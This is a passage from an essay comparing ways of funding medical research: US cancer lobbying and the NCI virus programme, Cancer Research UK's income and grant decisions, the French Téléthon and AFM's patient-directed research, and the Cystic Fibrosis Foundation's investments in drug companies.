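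How much it did cause is hard to say. Federal spending on medical research of all kinds was growing fast after the war, and Lasker was lobbying for much of that too. Her methods did not depend on mass donations. She gave money to the campaigns of sympathetic politicians in both parties, supplied Congress with witnesses, and had access to the White House, as the National Library of Medicine's *Biographical Overview* describes. She also compared the small sums for cancer with the defence budget, pointing out that cancer killed more Americans each year than war had. The society's donors paid for a national organisation that could put cancer on the radio and in magazines, and this probably made it easier for politicians to vote for the money. (Charities for the nerve disease ALS have also won federal money.)

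In December 1969 a committee that Lasker had founded ran a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* with the headline "MR. NIXON: YOU CAN CURE CANCER". It quoted the cancer specialist Sidney Farber, who believed that a cure was close and that finding it required only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon five months earlier. Lasker asked for a separate cancer agency that would report directly to the President, as the space agency did.

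James Shannon, a former director of the NIH, the NCI's parent body, wanted the NIH to distribute the extra money for basic research. He deplored policy made by "uncritical zealots" and experts in public relations. Academic researchers also opposed the plan. They and Shannon had something to lose, because the NIH was paying for a growing share of university research, but they also had a scientific objection. Sol Spiegelman, who ran a cancer institute at Columbia University, said that an all-out search for a cure would be like attempting a moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity".

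The National Cancer Act of 1971 was a compromise. The NCI stayed inside the NIH, but the President would appoint its director, and it would send its budget request straight to the White House. The act made $1.59 billion available over three years. It also provided for seventeen centres to screen and treat patients, which pleased people who thought research was getting too much of the money.

### Whether the campaigners pushed science towards promised cures

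The clearest case is chemotherapy. Farber had produced remissions in children with acute leukaemia by giving them drugs that block folic acid, a vitamin that dividing cells need. Lasker, whose husband had died of cancer in 1952, wanted treatments sooner and began promoting the testing of drugs. After hearing from Farber, Congress directed $3 million to chemotherapy in 1954. Three years later the NCI was spending almost half its budget on screening thousands of chemicals. The programme's first director predicted that a complete cure was "almost sure to follow".

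By the 1980s researchers had found about thirty drugs that worked against human cancers, especially in children. So campaigners did change what scientists worked on, and patients benefited, though much less than they had been promised. Drug screening also had a scientific rationale, since a drug can work before anyone understands why. The neglect of prevention is harder to defend. Some scientists and health officials complained in the 1950s and 1960s that campaigns against smoking and efforts to remove carcinogens from workplaces were getting too little support, although both were known to help.

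Critics of the war on cancer also pointed to the Special Virus Cancer Program, an NCI effort to find viruses that cause cancer in people and make vaccines against them. Its origins don't fit the charge very well, because scientists asked for the money. In 1953 other laboratories confirmed Ludwik Gross's finding that an extract containing a virus but no cells could give mice leukaemia. Researchers soon found more such viruses, including one that produced 23 kinds of tumour in hamsters. In 1958 the NCI's director and the Nobel laureate Wendell Stanley asked Congress to expand the work, and it added $1 million. Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* lists Enders, Salk and Sabin among the experts who met that September to plan the work. All three had recently worked on polio, which may help explain why a vaccine seemed reasonable to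 expect.

The programme came to rely on contracts instead of grants. A scientist who wants a grant proposes a project, and a panel of other scientists compares it with competing proposals. With a contract, the agency decides what work it needs and hires a laboratory to do it. Contracts suited some of the work, because researchers needed standard viruses, animals and cell cultures in bulk, and many of the cultures in use were contaminated or mislabelled. Few scientists would win a grant for fixing these problems, just as few had wanted to type polio strains for the March of Dimes.

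By 1973 so many scientists were complaining that the NCI's advisory board asked a committee under the biologist Norton Zinder to review the programme. The Cancer Letter's *VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants, Spread Work Among More Scientists*, from March 1974, reports the committee's findings. In the 1972 budget year the programme distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, an average of about $320,000. The whole NIH spent $120 million on 2,000 virology grants, an average of $60,000. Most of the contract reviewers held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 contractors often sat on the committee that judged their own work. Renewal was almost automatic, and some of the research was poor. Good scientists outside the programme could not get certain materials from it. The committee concluded that the targets had become "fuzzy" after 1964 while the money kept growing, so that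 the programme had become "an end in itself".

Zinder's committee nevertheless called the rationale for the search "well founded", thought the total spending on virology appropriate, and judged it probable that viruses caused some human cancers. Viruses do cause a minority of them. The committee wanted the NCI to end every existing contract within three years, open the work to competition, and give outsiders a majority on review groups. The advisory board adopted the recommendations as policy, according to the Cancer History Project.

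Defenders of the programme point to the later work its results made possible. Many of the animal viruses it studied were retroviruses, which copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. Some carry genes that make a cell multiply out of control. Biologists discovered that healthy human cells contain close relatives of these genes, and that these relatives can cause cancer when they mutate. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, is also a retrovirus, and when AIDS appeared in the 1980s, virologists already had methods for growing and identifying retroviruses. Baker quotes the geneticist Stephen O'Brien as saying that the money for the virus programme "did empower us" to recognise that AIDS was caused by a virus. He also quotes James Watson, who in 1982 called the belief that the programme had failed an "unfair public misconception".

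Baker had helped to run the programme and Watson had served on the NCI's advisory board, so neither was a neutral judge. They were probably right that the research was valuable, although, as with Curie's radium, it wasn't what the public had paid for. But Zinder's main complaint was about how the NCI chose the researchers, and later discoveries don't refute it. Open competition for the same $42 million might have produced the same tools and better experiments.

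The programme's effect on funding for other fields is also disputed. The Cancer Letter reported in June 1974 that the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria had accused the cancer programme on national television of taking money from basic research, and that members of the National Cancer Institute's advisory board partly agreed. According to a report held by the institute, others complained just as vehemently that the programme spent too much on basic research. Scientists supplied both the virus idea and the chemotherapy idea, and some were as optimistic as Lasker, so the evidence does not show that campaigners pushed reluctant scientists into bad work. The campaigners added the promise of results by a set date. The National Library of Medicine concludes that when no cure arrived within a few years, Lasker lost political influence and Americans grew more sceptical of medical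 science.

### Where Cancer Research UK's money comes from

Cancer Research UK has never relied on a legislature for most of its money. Two older charities merged to form it in 2002, and its *Annual report and accounts 2021/22* (2022) traces its work back 120 years. The following breakdown for the year to March 2026 comes from its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26*, except for the figure for wills, which comes from Civil Society's *Cancer Research UK to close two retail distribution centres amid shops review*.

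| Source | £ million | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts in wills | 250 | 36% |
| Regular and one-off gifts, events, companies, major donors | 233 | 33% |
| Shops and other trading | 140 | 20% |
| Royalties and grants | 65 | 9% |
| Investments and other | 8 | 1% |
| Total | 696 | 100% |

The charity spent £416 million on research. Of this, £185 million went to projects on particular cancers, £88 million to the basic biology of cancer, and £87 million to work relevant to every type, such as shared facilities. Most of the rest paid for administration and for turning discoveries into products.

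Some of these sources are less useful than their income before costs suggests. Cancer Research UK's *Outsmarting cancer Annual report and accounts 2024/25* (2025) also lists the cost of raising money from each source.

| Source, 2024/25 | Raised (£ million) | Cost (£ million) | Left over (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts in wills | 287.6 | 28.8 | 258.8 |
| Donations | 190.6 | 61.4 | 129.2 |
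| Events | 51.8 | 39.1 | 12.7 |
| Shops | 120.8 | 120.0 | 0.8 |

Wills supplied almost two-thirds of what was left. The shops, the part of the charity that most British people see, barely paid for themselves, and trading as a whole lost £1 million in 2025/26. The charity is closing almost 200 shops and opening larger ones out of town. Events don't earn much either. About 259,000 people took part in Race for Life, the charity's series of sponsored runs and walks, and raised about £37 million, according to Cancer Research UK's *Annual supporter update 2025/26*. That is about £143 per participant, much of it from several sponsors. A race or a shop may still be worth running at break-even if some of the people it introduces to the charity later set up a monthly payment or leave it money in their wills, but the accounts can't show how often this happens.

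Regular gifts come to about £65 million a year, roughly a third of donations. They are less than a tenth of total income, but the charity tells donors that regular gifts allow it to commit to long projects. It has to keep paying for advertising and face-to-face fundraisers to replace donors who cancel.

A gift in a will is much larger. Cancer Research UK receives more than 7,000 a year, according to its *Legal Professionals Hub*, so the average is probably somewhat under £40,000. These are still small donors in terms of influence, since £40,000 is less than 0.01 per cent of the charity's annual income. Once they have died, they also have less power than someone who gives £5 a month, who can cancel if they dislike the charity's decisions. The charity's largest source of money is therefore people it no longer has to answer to, although it does have to satisfy those who are writing their wills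 now.

Income from wills and royalties varies from year to year. Wills brought in £231 million in 2023/24, £288 million the next year, when the courts processed estates faster, and £250 million the year after. Royalties from abiraterone, a prostate cancer drug that the charity helped develop, fell from £21 million to £11 million in a year as patents expired.

Cancer Research UK has recently sought major donors as well. Its *2025/26 in review* (2026) reports that a campaign launched in 2024 has raised more than £260 million towards a £400 million target. One of the largest gifts, £9 million, will pay for six research fellowships, according to Civil Society's *Cancer Research UK announces £9m gift from charitable funder* (2026). The charity will match the gift with its own money, so a donor has some influence over how the charity spends other people's gifts. But £9 million is only about 1.3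 per cent of its annual income, and few donors can threaten an organisation of that size by leaving.

### Who decides what Cancer Research UK studies

Scientists apply for grants, and other scientists judge the applications. According to Cancer Research UK's *Funding committees*, expert reviewers assess each application, a panel or an interview sometimes follows, and one of several specialised committees makes the final decision. In 2021 the charity began to rely less on written reviews, which took up a lot of researchers' time, and more on panels that meet to discuss applications. Patients' representatives sit on some panels and committees alongside scientists and doctors, according to the charity's *Expert peer review*.

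A Research Committee of trustees, most of them professors, is above the funding committees. It approves the research strategy and large awards for facilities, and considers a review of each major institute. A council of unpaid trustees, which also includes people from business, has final authority. Donors have no vote on grants. At the end of March 2025, only £55 million of the money the charity held was tied to a named purpose.

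The system has not removed the conflict of interest that Zinder's committee found. In a specialised field, the people best able to judge a proposal are often applying for money themselves. Cancer Research UK expects the researchers it funds to review other applications. It publishes a list of committee members who received grants during the year, so outsiders can at least see where a conflict might have arisen.

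There is little sign that public taste decides which cancers the charity funds. In 2024/25 it spent £29 million on bowel cancer and £16 million each on breast cancer, lung cancer and leukaemia. Breast cancer has long been a popular cause, so a charity that simply followed its donors would probably have put it first. Lung cancer kills the most people in Britain, so deaths alone would justify giving it more. Research prospects and the number of good applicants also affect these totals.

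### The cuts of 2020

When Britain went into lockdown in March 2020, Cancer Research UK had to close its second-hand shops and call off fundraising races and other mass events. In April it announced that it would cut grants it had already awarded by up to 10 per cent, saving about £44 million. Laboratories had to delay experiments or lose staff, through no fault of their own, because the charity had lost fundraising income.

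The Charity Commission's *Financial history CANCER RESEARCH UK* gives the charity's income as £582 million in the year to March 2021 and £668 million in the following year. Trading accounts for about three-quarters of the difference, because it brought in £48 million in the pandemic year and £111 million in the next. Donations and gifts in wills were only £12 million lower in the pandemic year. The charity ended that year with £11.5 million more income than expenditure, partly because it had cut research spending.

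A fairly small fall in donations could threaten research because the charity promises grants for up to five years and pays for them largely with money it has not yet raised. In March 2025 it owed £295 million in grants due within a year and had £320 million in reserves, enough for about five months of its spending. It has since replaced its policy of holding three to five months' spending with a minimum of three months, and it ran a planned deficit of £59 million in 2025/26. This gives laboratories more money now but leaves the charity with less in reserve if fundraising stops again.

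### What each model needs

The American model needs a legislature that is willing to pay, and campaigners have to persuade it again every year. The 1971 Act did not guarantee future funding. For the 1975 budget year, the NCI asked for the full $750 million that a bill to renew the act would allow, and the White House budget office cut this to $600 million. The administration had also withheld some of the money Congress voted for 1973 until the courts made it release the funds. Inflation offset most of the budget's growth during the 1970s. In good years, though, no other model raises money as fast. The NCI's budget grew eightfold between 1946 and 1947 without any charity having to find millions of new donors. The drawback is that elected officials and agency staff control the money, and campaigners who want more of it are tempted to promise a cure.

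Cancer Research UK is almost free of that dependence. It received only about £1.5 million in government grants in 2024/25. It needs a public that is used to giving and trusts it to spend the money well, and it spends heavily to maintain that habit and trust. In 2025/26, it spent 25p of every pound donated on raising money, about twice the share that the Institut Pasteur reports.

Cancer Research UK also benefits from a British habit of leaving money to charities of all kinds in wills. Remember Charity's *Legacy income holds strong in 2025* puts British charities' income from wills at more than £4.4 billion that year, with a gift to charity in 17.4 per cent of the estates that went through probate. Cancer Research UK receives roughly 6 per cent of the total. A new charity could hold a sponsored race within a year, but it might wait decades for much income from wills, because most of its supporters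 would still be alive.

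## The French Téléthon and research directed by patients' families

The Association française contre les myopathies (AFM), an association of people with muscle-wasting diseases and their parents, built a large income much faster than Cancer Research UK. In December 1987 it held its first Téléthon on a public television channel, and viewers pledged more than 181 million francs (€27.6 million). The Téléthon still supplies three-quarters of AFM's income. Patients and parents also make the final decisions about which research that money funds. This is a stronger form of lay control than the American Cancer Society's, where Mary Lasker's wealthy allies were in charge.

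Yolaine de Kepper, a mother of seven, founded AFM in 1958. Four of her sons had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles, mostly in boys, and usually kills them as young adults. Doctors had little to offer. *La gestion de la recherche par les malades* (Rabeharisoa and Callon, 1999) reports that for a long time parents were told either to take the child home and not love him, or to leave him at the hospital, which would tell them when he was dead.

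### The American telethon and its critics

Bernard Barataud and Pierre Birambeau, two fathers of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, brought the telethon to France from the United States, according to Blick's *Le Téléthon 2026 s’est soldé avec 83,8 millions d’euros de promesses* (2026). The comedian Jerry Lewis hosted the American telethon for the Muscular Dystrophy Association every Labor Day weekend from 1966 to 2010. It raised more than $2 billion for clinics, equipment and research. Lewis called the children who appeared on it "Jerry's kids".

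Some of the people Jerry Lewis's telethon was meant to help came to hate it. Evan Kemp, a lawyer with a neuromuscular disease, argued in *The New York Times* in 1981 that the telethon raised money by making viewers pity disabled people. It showed them mostly as helpless children waiting for a cure, although many were adults who wanted jobs and accessible buildings. Employers who pitied them were unlikely to hire them. In a 1990 magazine article, Lewis imagined having muscular dystrophy and called himself "half a person". The next year Mike Ervin and Cris Matthews, a brother and sister who had both been poster children for the Muscular Dystrophy Association, started the protest group Jerry's Orphans.

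Lewis's defenders pointed to what the money bought, and many families were grateful for it. Both sides may have been right. The critics objected to showing individual beneficiaries, which is one of the better-supported ways to increase donations. Any harm this does falls on disabled people, is very hard to measure, and doesn't appear in a charity's accounts. The association dropped the telethon after the 2014 broadcast.

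The French Téléthon also puts sick children on television, and some disabled activists in France have made the same complaint about it. AFM has a better answer than the American association had, because people with the diseases and their parents run it, and they have campaigned for disabled people's rights as well as for cures. AFM introduced electric wheelchairs to France in 1972 and then lobbied for decades to have their cost covered. National health insurance began covering wheelchairs in full in December 2025. In 2025, AFM spent €41.2 million on care and support for families, about two-thirds of what it spent on research.

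### How the Téléthon raises its money

The campaign centres on thirty hours of television on one weekend in early December. France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, produces the programme, and viewers pledge money by telephone or online while a counter shows the running total. Meanwhile, volunteers hold local events. AFM-Téléthon's *Rapport annuel & financier 2025* reports 260,000 volunteers and 22,000 events that year, in more than 13,000 towns and villages. AFM announces the final total the following spring.

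The 2026 Téléthon ended in the early hours of 6 December with pledges of €83,819,032, according to Blick, slightly more than the €83.5 million pledged by the end of the 2025 broadcast. The final total is usually higher because people keep giving afterwards. In 2025 it was €100.5 million, 20 per cent more than the broadcast pledges. In 2019 the total rose 17 per cent after the broadcast, from €74.5 million to €87.0 million, according to Institut de Myologie's *87 026 262 euros were raised for the 2019 Telethon* (2020). If 2026 follows the same pattern, the final total will be between €98 million and €101 million.

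The Téléthon's record is still the €106 million it raised in 2006. The total had fallen to €85.8 million by 2018, according to Institut de Myologie's *85 844 117 euros*, and then recovered. But French prices have risen by more than a third since 2006, so the 2025 total is worth roughly 30 per cent less than the record was. AFM-Téléthon's *Téléthon 2024 Extra-ordinaire collecte finale* (2025) credits that year's €96.6 million to "millions" of donors, volunteers and partners. If at least two million people gave, the average per donor was under €50.

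AFM's income for 2025 came from the following sources.

| Source | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Téléthon: telephone, internet and post | 60.2 | 45% |
| Téléthon: local events | 34.0 | 25% |
| Téléthon: companies, other partners and a raffle | 6.3 | 5% |
| Public funding for a residential care centre | 9.6 | 7% |
| Investments | 8.2 | 6% |
| Wills and life insurance | 7.4 | 6% |
| Other | 7.7 | 6% |
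| Total | 133.5 | 100% |

Fundraising cost €14.1 million, or about €12 for every €100 raised from the public. That rate is about the same as the Institut Pasteur's and half of Cancer Research UK's. Free publicity helps keep the cost down. AFM contributed only €1.6 million towards producing thirty hours of national television.

This makes AFM very dependent on one broadcaster. The March of Dimes recovered from losing its cinema collections, but AFM would lose a far larger share of its income if France Télévisions dropped the Téléthon. Income from wills also protects AFM much less than it protects Cancer Research UK. Other causes want the airtime too. In 2009 Pierre Bergé, who ran an AIDS charity, accused the Téléthon of living off the generosity that other causes needed. The dispute reached the prime minister, who asked the broadcasting regulator in 2010 to look at charities' access to television,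 according to the government's reply to a question from the deputy Daniel Boisserie. France Télévisions reaffirmed its commitment, but its agreement with AFM had expired and they had to negotiate a new one.

### Families who direct the research

AFM's board has twenty members, all of them patients or patients' parents. In 2025 they included an accountant, a police officer, a farmer and a retired engineer. Laurence Tiennot-Herment, the president, said in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L’AFM un acteur de changements* that at AFM the people affected by the disease make the decisions, "and that changes everything". The board meets about every six weeks to set the research strategy, and a smaller executive drawn from it makes operational decisions. A scientific council of 83 researchers, more than half of them working outside France, assesses proposals with the help of some 6,000 outside experts.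 The council only advises the board, which funded 106 of the 376 new proposals the council examined in 2025.

Rabeharisoa and Callon studied how this arrangement came about. In the 1970s hardly any scientists worked on these diseases, so the families knew more than anyone else. They counted the patients in France and sent them questionnaires. They also filmed and photographed patients so that doctors could compare cases and describe how each disease progressed. Later they organised DNA collections and wrote up what they had learned about the least-known diseases. A research director at one company told the sociologists that some projects would not have happened without AFM's money and, still more, its patients' willingness to take part in studies.

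Barataud, a former technician and trade unionist at the state electricity company, took charge of AFM in the early 1980s. AFM set up its scientific council in 1981, but the families were wary of depending on it. Callon describes them as trusting science while distrusting scientists. They had realised that a researcher who became too close to AFM could end up steering it, so they kept several advisers on any subject and acted on a scientist's claims only after others had confirmed them. They visited laboratories, brought papers they had read, and openly criticised the laboratories they thought badly run. At AFM's international conference, held every two years, researchers could present only work less than six months old. Scientists admitted that the families often asked questions they couldn't answer.

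Checking one expert against another is useful to any lay funder. A parent cannot judge whether a proposed gene therapy will work, but she can notice that two specialists disagree and ask each of them why. The method fails when all the specialists make the same mistake. It also takes a great deal of time, which parents of a child with a fatal disease will spend but most donors won't.

Rabeharisoa and Callon were sympathetic observers. They used AFM's databases and let its questions shape their research, and Rabeharisoa said that their institute had a role in AFM's strategy. They also knew that the evidence on patients' health was incomplete. When someone at their 1999 seminar asked what AFM had done for patients' health, Rabeharisoa replied that AFM was very discreet about that calculation and preferred to stress that patients lived longer and received better care.

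A small group of lay people controls AFM. The association had 4,135 members in 2025, and their annual assembly elects the board. In 1999 it had 3,000 member families, when perhaps 100,000 people in France had a neuromuscular disease. Joining meant making a private illness public, which many people did not want to do. The millions who give to the Téléthon have no vote. Tiennot-Herment, whose son had Duchenne, also holds a good deal of power. She has been president since 2003 and has also acted as chief executive since 2023, and she chairs two of AFM's laboratories. AFM has paid its president since 2005, and she received about €100,000 in 2025.

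### Généthon and the maps of the genome

AFM used the Téléthon's income to open its own laboratory, Généthon, in 1990. The laboratory's first task was to map the human genome, the complete set of human DNA, rather than to study muscle disease.

The families wanted a map of the genome because researchers must find the faulty gene before they can treat an inherited disease at its source. In 1990 nobody could read through the genome's three billion letters to look for a gene, so researchers relied on markers, which are places where one person's DNA often differs from another's. Parents' chromosomes exchange segments before they pass to a child, so the closer two points are on a chromosome, the more likely they are to stay together. If a marker and a disease become separated in 2 out of 100 children, the faulty gene lies about two centimorgans from the marker, which is roughly two million letters.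 With enough markers and DNA from enough affected families, researchers can narrow the search to a short stretch.

A genetic map gives the order of the markers and the distances between them. A physical map is a set of overlapping pieces of DNA, stored in order so that researchers who know roughly where a gene is can take out the pieces that cover it. Généthon made both kinds between 1992 and 1996, and its final genetic map had more than 5,000 markers. *Socializing Genetic Diseases* describes how Généthon published the maps for anyone to use and, in 1993, presented the physical maps to UNESCO as a heritage of humanity.

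Laboratories around the world used Généthon's maps, and they probably found many disease genes some years earlier as a result. AFM's annual report calls the maps the starting point for decoding the human genome. This is too generous, because the publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and other groups were also making maps.

Families affected by rare neuromuscular diseases paid for a genetic map that everyone could use because there were dozens of these diseases, and the genes behind most of them were unknown. Searching for each gene separately would have meant making new markers every time, while one map helped with all the searches. The map also gave AFM a political argument. Rabeharisoa and Callon found that throughout the 1980s and 1990s AFM worked to connect its members' diseases with the general interest, so that the state and drug companies would have their own reasons to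 invest. Few companies would develop a drug for a few hundred French boys, but more might invest in a method for delivering genes that could also treat cancer.

The board could commit quickly to mapping because it did not need a committee of established scientists to agree. The March of Dimes had used the same freedom for its polio typing programme. The drawback, as with the American cancer virus contracts, was that the work did not face open competition.

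### What the auditors found

French law allows the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, to examine how charities use money they raise from the public. It inspected AFM's accounts for 1993 and published its findings in *Association française contre les myopathies* (1996). According to Rabeharisoa and Callon, the court found the accounts transparent and consistent with AFM's mission to care for patients and cure them. But the court was surprised that AFM invited research proposals long after it had collected the donations, and that AFM's scientific council had examined only 38 per cent of the spending on basic research.

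AFM did not consider the second finding a lapse. It replied that the executive of its board made funding decisions and did not delegate them to scientists. It said that inviting proposals was one part of a wider strategy, and that the timing depended on coordination with the government and others. It saw its job as fighting neglected diseases, not collecting money and dividing it among laboratories.

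This explains who should make the final decision, but a lay board can keep the last word and still ask scientists for their opinion of every large project. A parent who wants to check one expert against another would find those opinions useful. The court's figure of 38 per cent means that most of the spending went without a review that could have caught poor work. It doesn't prove that AFM funded poor work, and the maps suggest that some of what the council did not review was excellent.

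AFM now reviews more of its research. Special committees evaluate its laboratories and large strategic projects, and report to the scientific council. But only €9.9 million of the €62.6 million that AFM spent on research in 2025, or 16 per cent, went through open calls for proposals. Half of the total went to laboratories that AFM founded and controls with a majority of the votes. Its board will find it harder to end a weak project there than a board that can simply decline to renew a grant.

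The audits also give donors a protection that Pasteur's subscribers lacked. The court audited AFM again for its accounts from 1994 to 2001 (Cour des comptes, 2004) and later for those from 2008 to 2013. According to AFM, the court concluded in the last audit that the spending matched what the appeals had promised. AFM also answered about 19,500 questions from the public in 2025.

### When the state announced a billion francs

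AFM's efforts to involve the government put its donations at risk. Around the time of one Téléthon in the late 1990s, the state announced one billion francs for the Génopole, a genetics research campus that AFM had helped create. The sum was more than five times what viewers had pledged in 1987. The announcement surprised AFM, and pledges began to fall because people thought the state was taking over its work. AFM quickly went to the prime minister, who publicly explained that the government would invest in genetics generally while AFM would continue to concentrate on neuromuscular diseases.

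The sociologists give no figure for the fall, so we can't tell how serious it was or whether pledges might have dipped anyway. But their explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a news story about government funding can crowd out donations before the state could have spent much of the money. AFM could correct the misunderstanding because it had access to the prime minister. It could also name work that the government's billion would not pay for. A charity for genetics in general would have had much more trouble responding.

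### The dispute over embryo research

In 2005 AFM and Inserm, the French public institute for medical research, founded a laboratory called I-Stem to work on stem cells, which can develop into other types of cell. Some of the first stem cells it used came from human embryos. Late in 2006 several Catholic bishops and diocesan officials objected to the Téléthon because it paid for research that destroyed embryos. They also objected to genetic testing that lets parents choose embryos without an inherited disease. Some asked AFM to let Catholics restrict their gifts so that none of their money would go to such work, but AFM refused.

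The bishops did not change the research agenda. In 2025, the year of I-Stem's twentieth anniversary, AFM gave it €4.3 million, about 7 per cent of AFM's research spending. I-Stem's work now includes both screening drugs on cells that carry a disease and a trial of cells grown from embryonic stem cells to treat a rare form of blindness. The 2006 Téléthon set a fundraising record that still stands. Some Catholics may not have given, but other donors more than made up for it, and the publicity perhaps helped.

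AFM could refuse because the objectors were a minority of its donors and its board was united. Board members had a personal stake in the research and did not need the approval of any one group of viewers. A charity that relied on one religious community, or on a few major donors with similar views, would have found it harder to refuse.

### From genes to treatments

AFM's first success in gene therapy came in 2000, when doctors in Paris treated children who had been born without a working immune system. They used a virus to carry a healthy copy of the missing gene into the children's cells. AFM's history calls this its first great therapeutic victory, but leaves out that several of the children later developed leukaemia and that one of them died. The leukaemia developed because the new gene had landed beside one that can cause cancer. Most of the children did gain a working immune system,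 and researchers later designed safer viruses.

Of the diseases that AFM's own members have, spinal muscular atrophy is the clearest success. Babies with the disease lack a protein that nerve cells in the spinal cord need, and those with the most severe form used to die before the age of two. Judith Melki, who now chairs AFM's scientific council, led the team that identified the gene responsible in the 1990s. Généthon later did early work on a virus that could deliver a healthy copy of the gene to the spinal cord. An American company developed this approach into a drug, which regulators approved in the United States in 2019 and in Europe and Japan in 2020. Treatment works best before symptoms appear, so AFM pressed for a test at birth, and France has screened every newborn since September 2025. Blick, citing the Téléthon's organisers, describes twins who had the gene therapy at fifteen days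 old and have no symptoms.

AFM deserves part of the credit for the gene therapy, but other laboratories and the company that sells it did much of the development. Doctors already had another effective drug for the disease by the time the therapy was approved. The company launched it in the United States at about $2.1 million a patient, so donors who had paid for the early research paid again for the drug through taxes and insurance.

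Duchenne, the disease that led de Kepper to found AFM, has proved much harder to treat. Its gene is one of the largest in the human body and won't fit inside the virus used to deliver it, so Généthon built a shortened version. In May 2025 it reported on the first five boys treated, aged six to ten, some of whom it had followed for two years. Those who had the effective dose kept or improved their ability to move, and their blood contained less of an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. Five boys are too few to prove that the treatment works, particularly because Duchenne progresses at different speeds in different boys. Généthon therefore started a larger trial in September 2025. It will include 72 boys who can still walk, and neither their families nor the doctors will know who has received the treatment. In December 2026 Blick still called Duchenne incurable, and a boy with the disease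 appeared on the Téléthon as one of those waiting for a treatment.

The general method has so far done more for some other diseases than for Duchenne. AFM and its laboratories support 40 trials for 33 diseases, including diseases of the blood, liver and eyes, and 25 of the trials use gene therapy. The families accepted this from the start. They were probably right to, because research confined to Duchenne would have lacked the maps and the experience gained from easier diseases. But de Kepper's sons, and a generation of boys after them, did not benefit.

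Success has also made the work more expensive. Généthon's director says it has more treatments ready for human trials than it can afford to test. Tiennot-Herment estimates that completing the Duchenne trial and bringing the treatment to market would cost nearly €100 million, about as much as one Téléthon raises.

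## The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and its investments in drug companies

AFM opened its own laboratory and now has more treatments than it can afford to test. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity for another inherited disease, instead paid a company to look for drugs, and would receive a share of any sales. The search succeeded, and in 2014 the foundation sold most of its share for $3.3 billion, about thirty times what the Téléthon raises in a year.

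Cystic fibrosis fills the lungs and pancreas with thick mucus, which causes infections and poor digestion. It affects about 30,000 people in the United States and 70,000 worldwide. Parents set up the foundation in 1955, when few children with the disease lived long enough to start school. They paid for research and care with donations and local fundraising events. By 1998 the median predicted age of survival was 32.

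Scientists supported by the foundation helped find the faulty gene in 1989, and families hoped that drugs would soon follow. Over the next decade the foundation helped bring two drugs for the symptoms to market, but nobody had a promising treatment for the underlying defect. Companies saw little to gain from looking for one because there were so few patients. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Our Venture Philanthropy Model* describes how its president, Robert Beall, telephoned drug companies to offer them money, and only two called back.

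The foundation calls this approach venture philanthropy. A charity pays part of a company's research costs, so the company loses less if the drug fails, and the charity may receive a percentage of sales as royalties if the drug succeeds. The foundation had already tried this on a smaller scale. According to Proto (2013), it was earning royalties from TOBI, an inhaled antibiotic it had helped develop in the 1990s.

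### Why the science suited a company

The gene carries the instructions for a protein called CFTR, which forms a channel that lets chloride through the cell surface. Mucus thickens when the channel doesn't work. Vertex, the company that eventually made the drugs, describes two ways the channel can fail. With the most common mutation, F508del, too little of the protein reaches the cell surface. With a rarer one, G551D, the protein gets there but doesn't let enough chloride through. A drug that brings more protein to the surface is called a corrector, and one that makes the channel open more often is called a potentiator.

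Researchers could therefore add a chemical to a dish of cells with the faulty protein and see whether more chloride moved, without first having to understand how the chemical worked. A robot could repeat the test thousands of times a day.

The foundation also had resources that a company would need later, as Beall's successor, Preston Campbell, describes (Campbell, 2018, *Proceedings of 2nd Annual Charles River World Congress*). Patients attended its network of specialist clinics, which ran 50 trials in 2017 alone, and a registry of their health helped researchers design trials. The foundation also supplied companies with tests that used airway cells from lung transplant patients, and it placed academic scientists in each company's programme.

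Louis DeGennaro, who ran the Leukemia & Lymphoma Society, told other charities that the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had invested only after the gene was known. "They no longer had to solve the science problem," he said in News Sniffer's *Are risks worth the rewards when nonprofits act like venture capitalists?* He thought the method was probably wrong for a charity that still had one to solve. This is good advice, but it makes the foundation's investment sound safer than it was, because in 2000 nobody knew whether any chemical could repair the protein.

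Knowing a disease's genetic cause was not enough to attract companies either. Scientists have understood the molecular cause of sickle cell disease since the 1950s, and about three times as many Americans have it as have cystic fibrosis. But *Comparison of US Federal and Foundation Funding of Research* found that cystic fibrosis consistently received more research money and had more than twice as many industry-funded trials. The comparison can't isolate the foundation's effect, because the diseases differ in other ways. Sickle cell disease mostly affects black Americans, who have on average had less money to give and less attention from medicine. A system that depends on families' fundraising will tend to favour diseases that affect families who can raise more.

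### From the first contract to a drug

The foundation chose Aurora Biosciences, a small San Diego company that specialised in automated screening. Paul Negulescu, then Aurora's director of cell biology, later called the foundation's approach to the company "an unusual, unprecedented request". Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora in 2001 and continued the programme. The foundation and its drug-development affiliate agreed to make the following payments.

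| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | About $2 million | Trying out a screening system |
| May 2000 | About $30 million over five years, or $46.9 million if drugs reached clinical milestones | Screening chemicals and producing two or three drug candidates |
| May 2004 | About $21 million for 2004 and 2005 | Turning the best chemicals into possible drugs |
| January 2006 | About $22 million until early 2008 | Correctors |
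| March 2006 | About $13.3 million until the end of 2007 | First human trials of the potentiator VX-770 |
| April 2011 | Up to $75 million over five years | VX-661 and other correctors |

Bioprocess Online's *Aurora Biosciences Receives Funding from the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* (2000) gives both figures for the May 2000 contract, then the largest a voluntary health organisation had awarded for drug discovery. The foundation now puts its first large investment in Aurora at $40 million, perhaps because it counts only some of the milestone payments. The later amounts come from announcements by Vertex (2004, 2006) and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (2006), and from the foundation's *CF Foundation Announces Investment to Speed Development of Additional Drugs* (2011).

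The contract that the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Aurora Biosciences (2000) signed on 19 May 2000 shows how the payments worked. The foundation paid an annual fee for access to Aurora's technology and covered the cost of an agreed number of staff. It could not get this money back if the search failed. It also owed Aurora a further payment at each of four milestones:

1. a working test for a target in the diseased cell
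2. a "validated hit", a chemical whose effect in the test Aurora had confirmed
3. a "lead", a hit good enough for chemists to improve
4. a development candidate, a chemical that might become a drug

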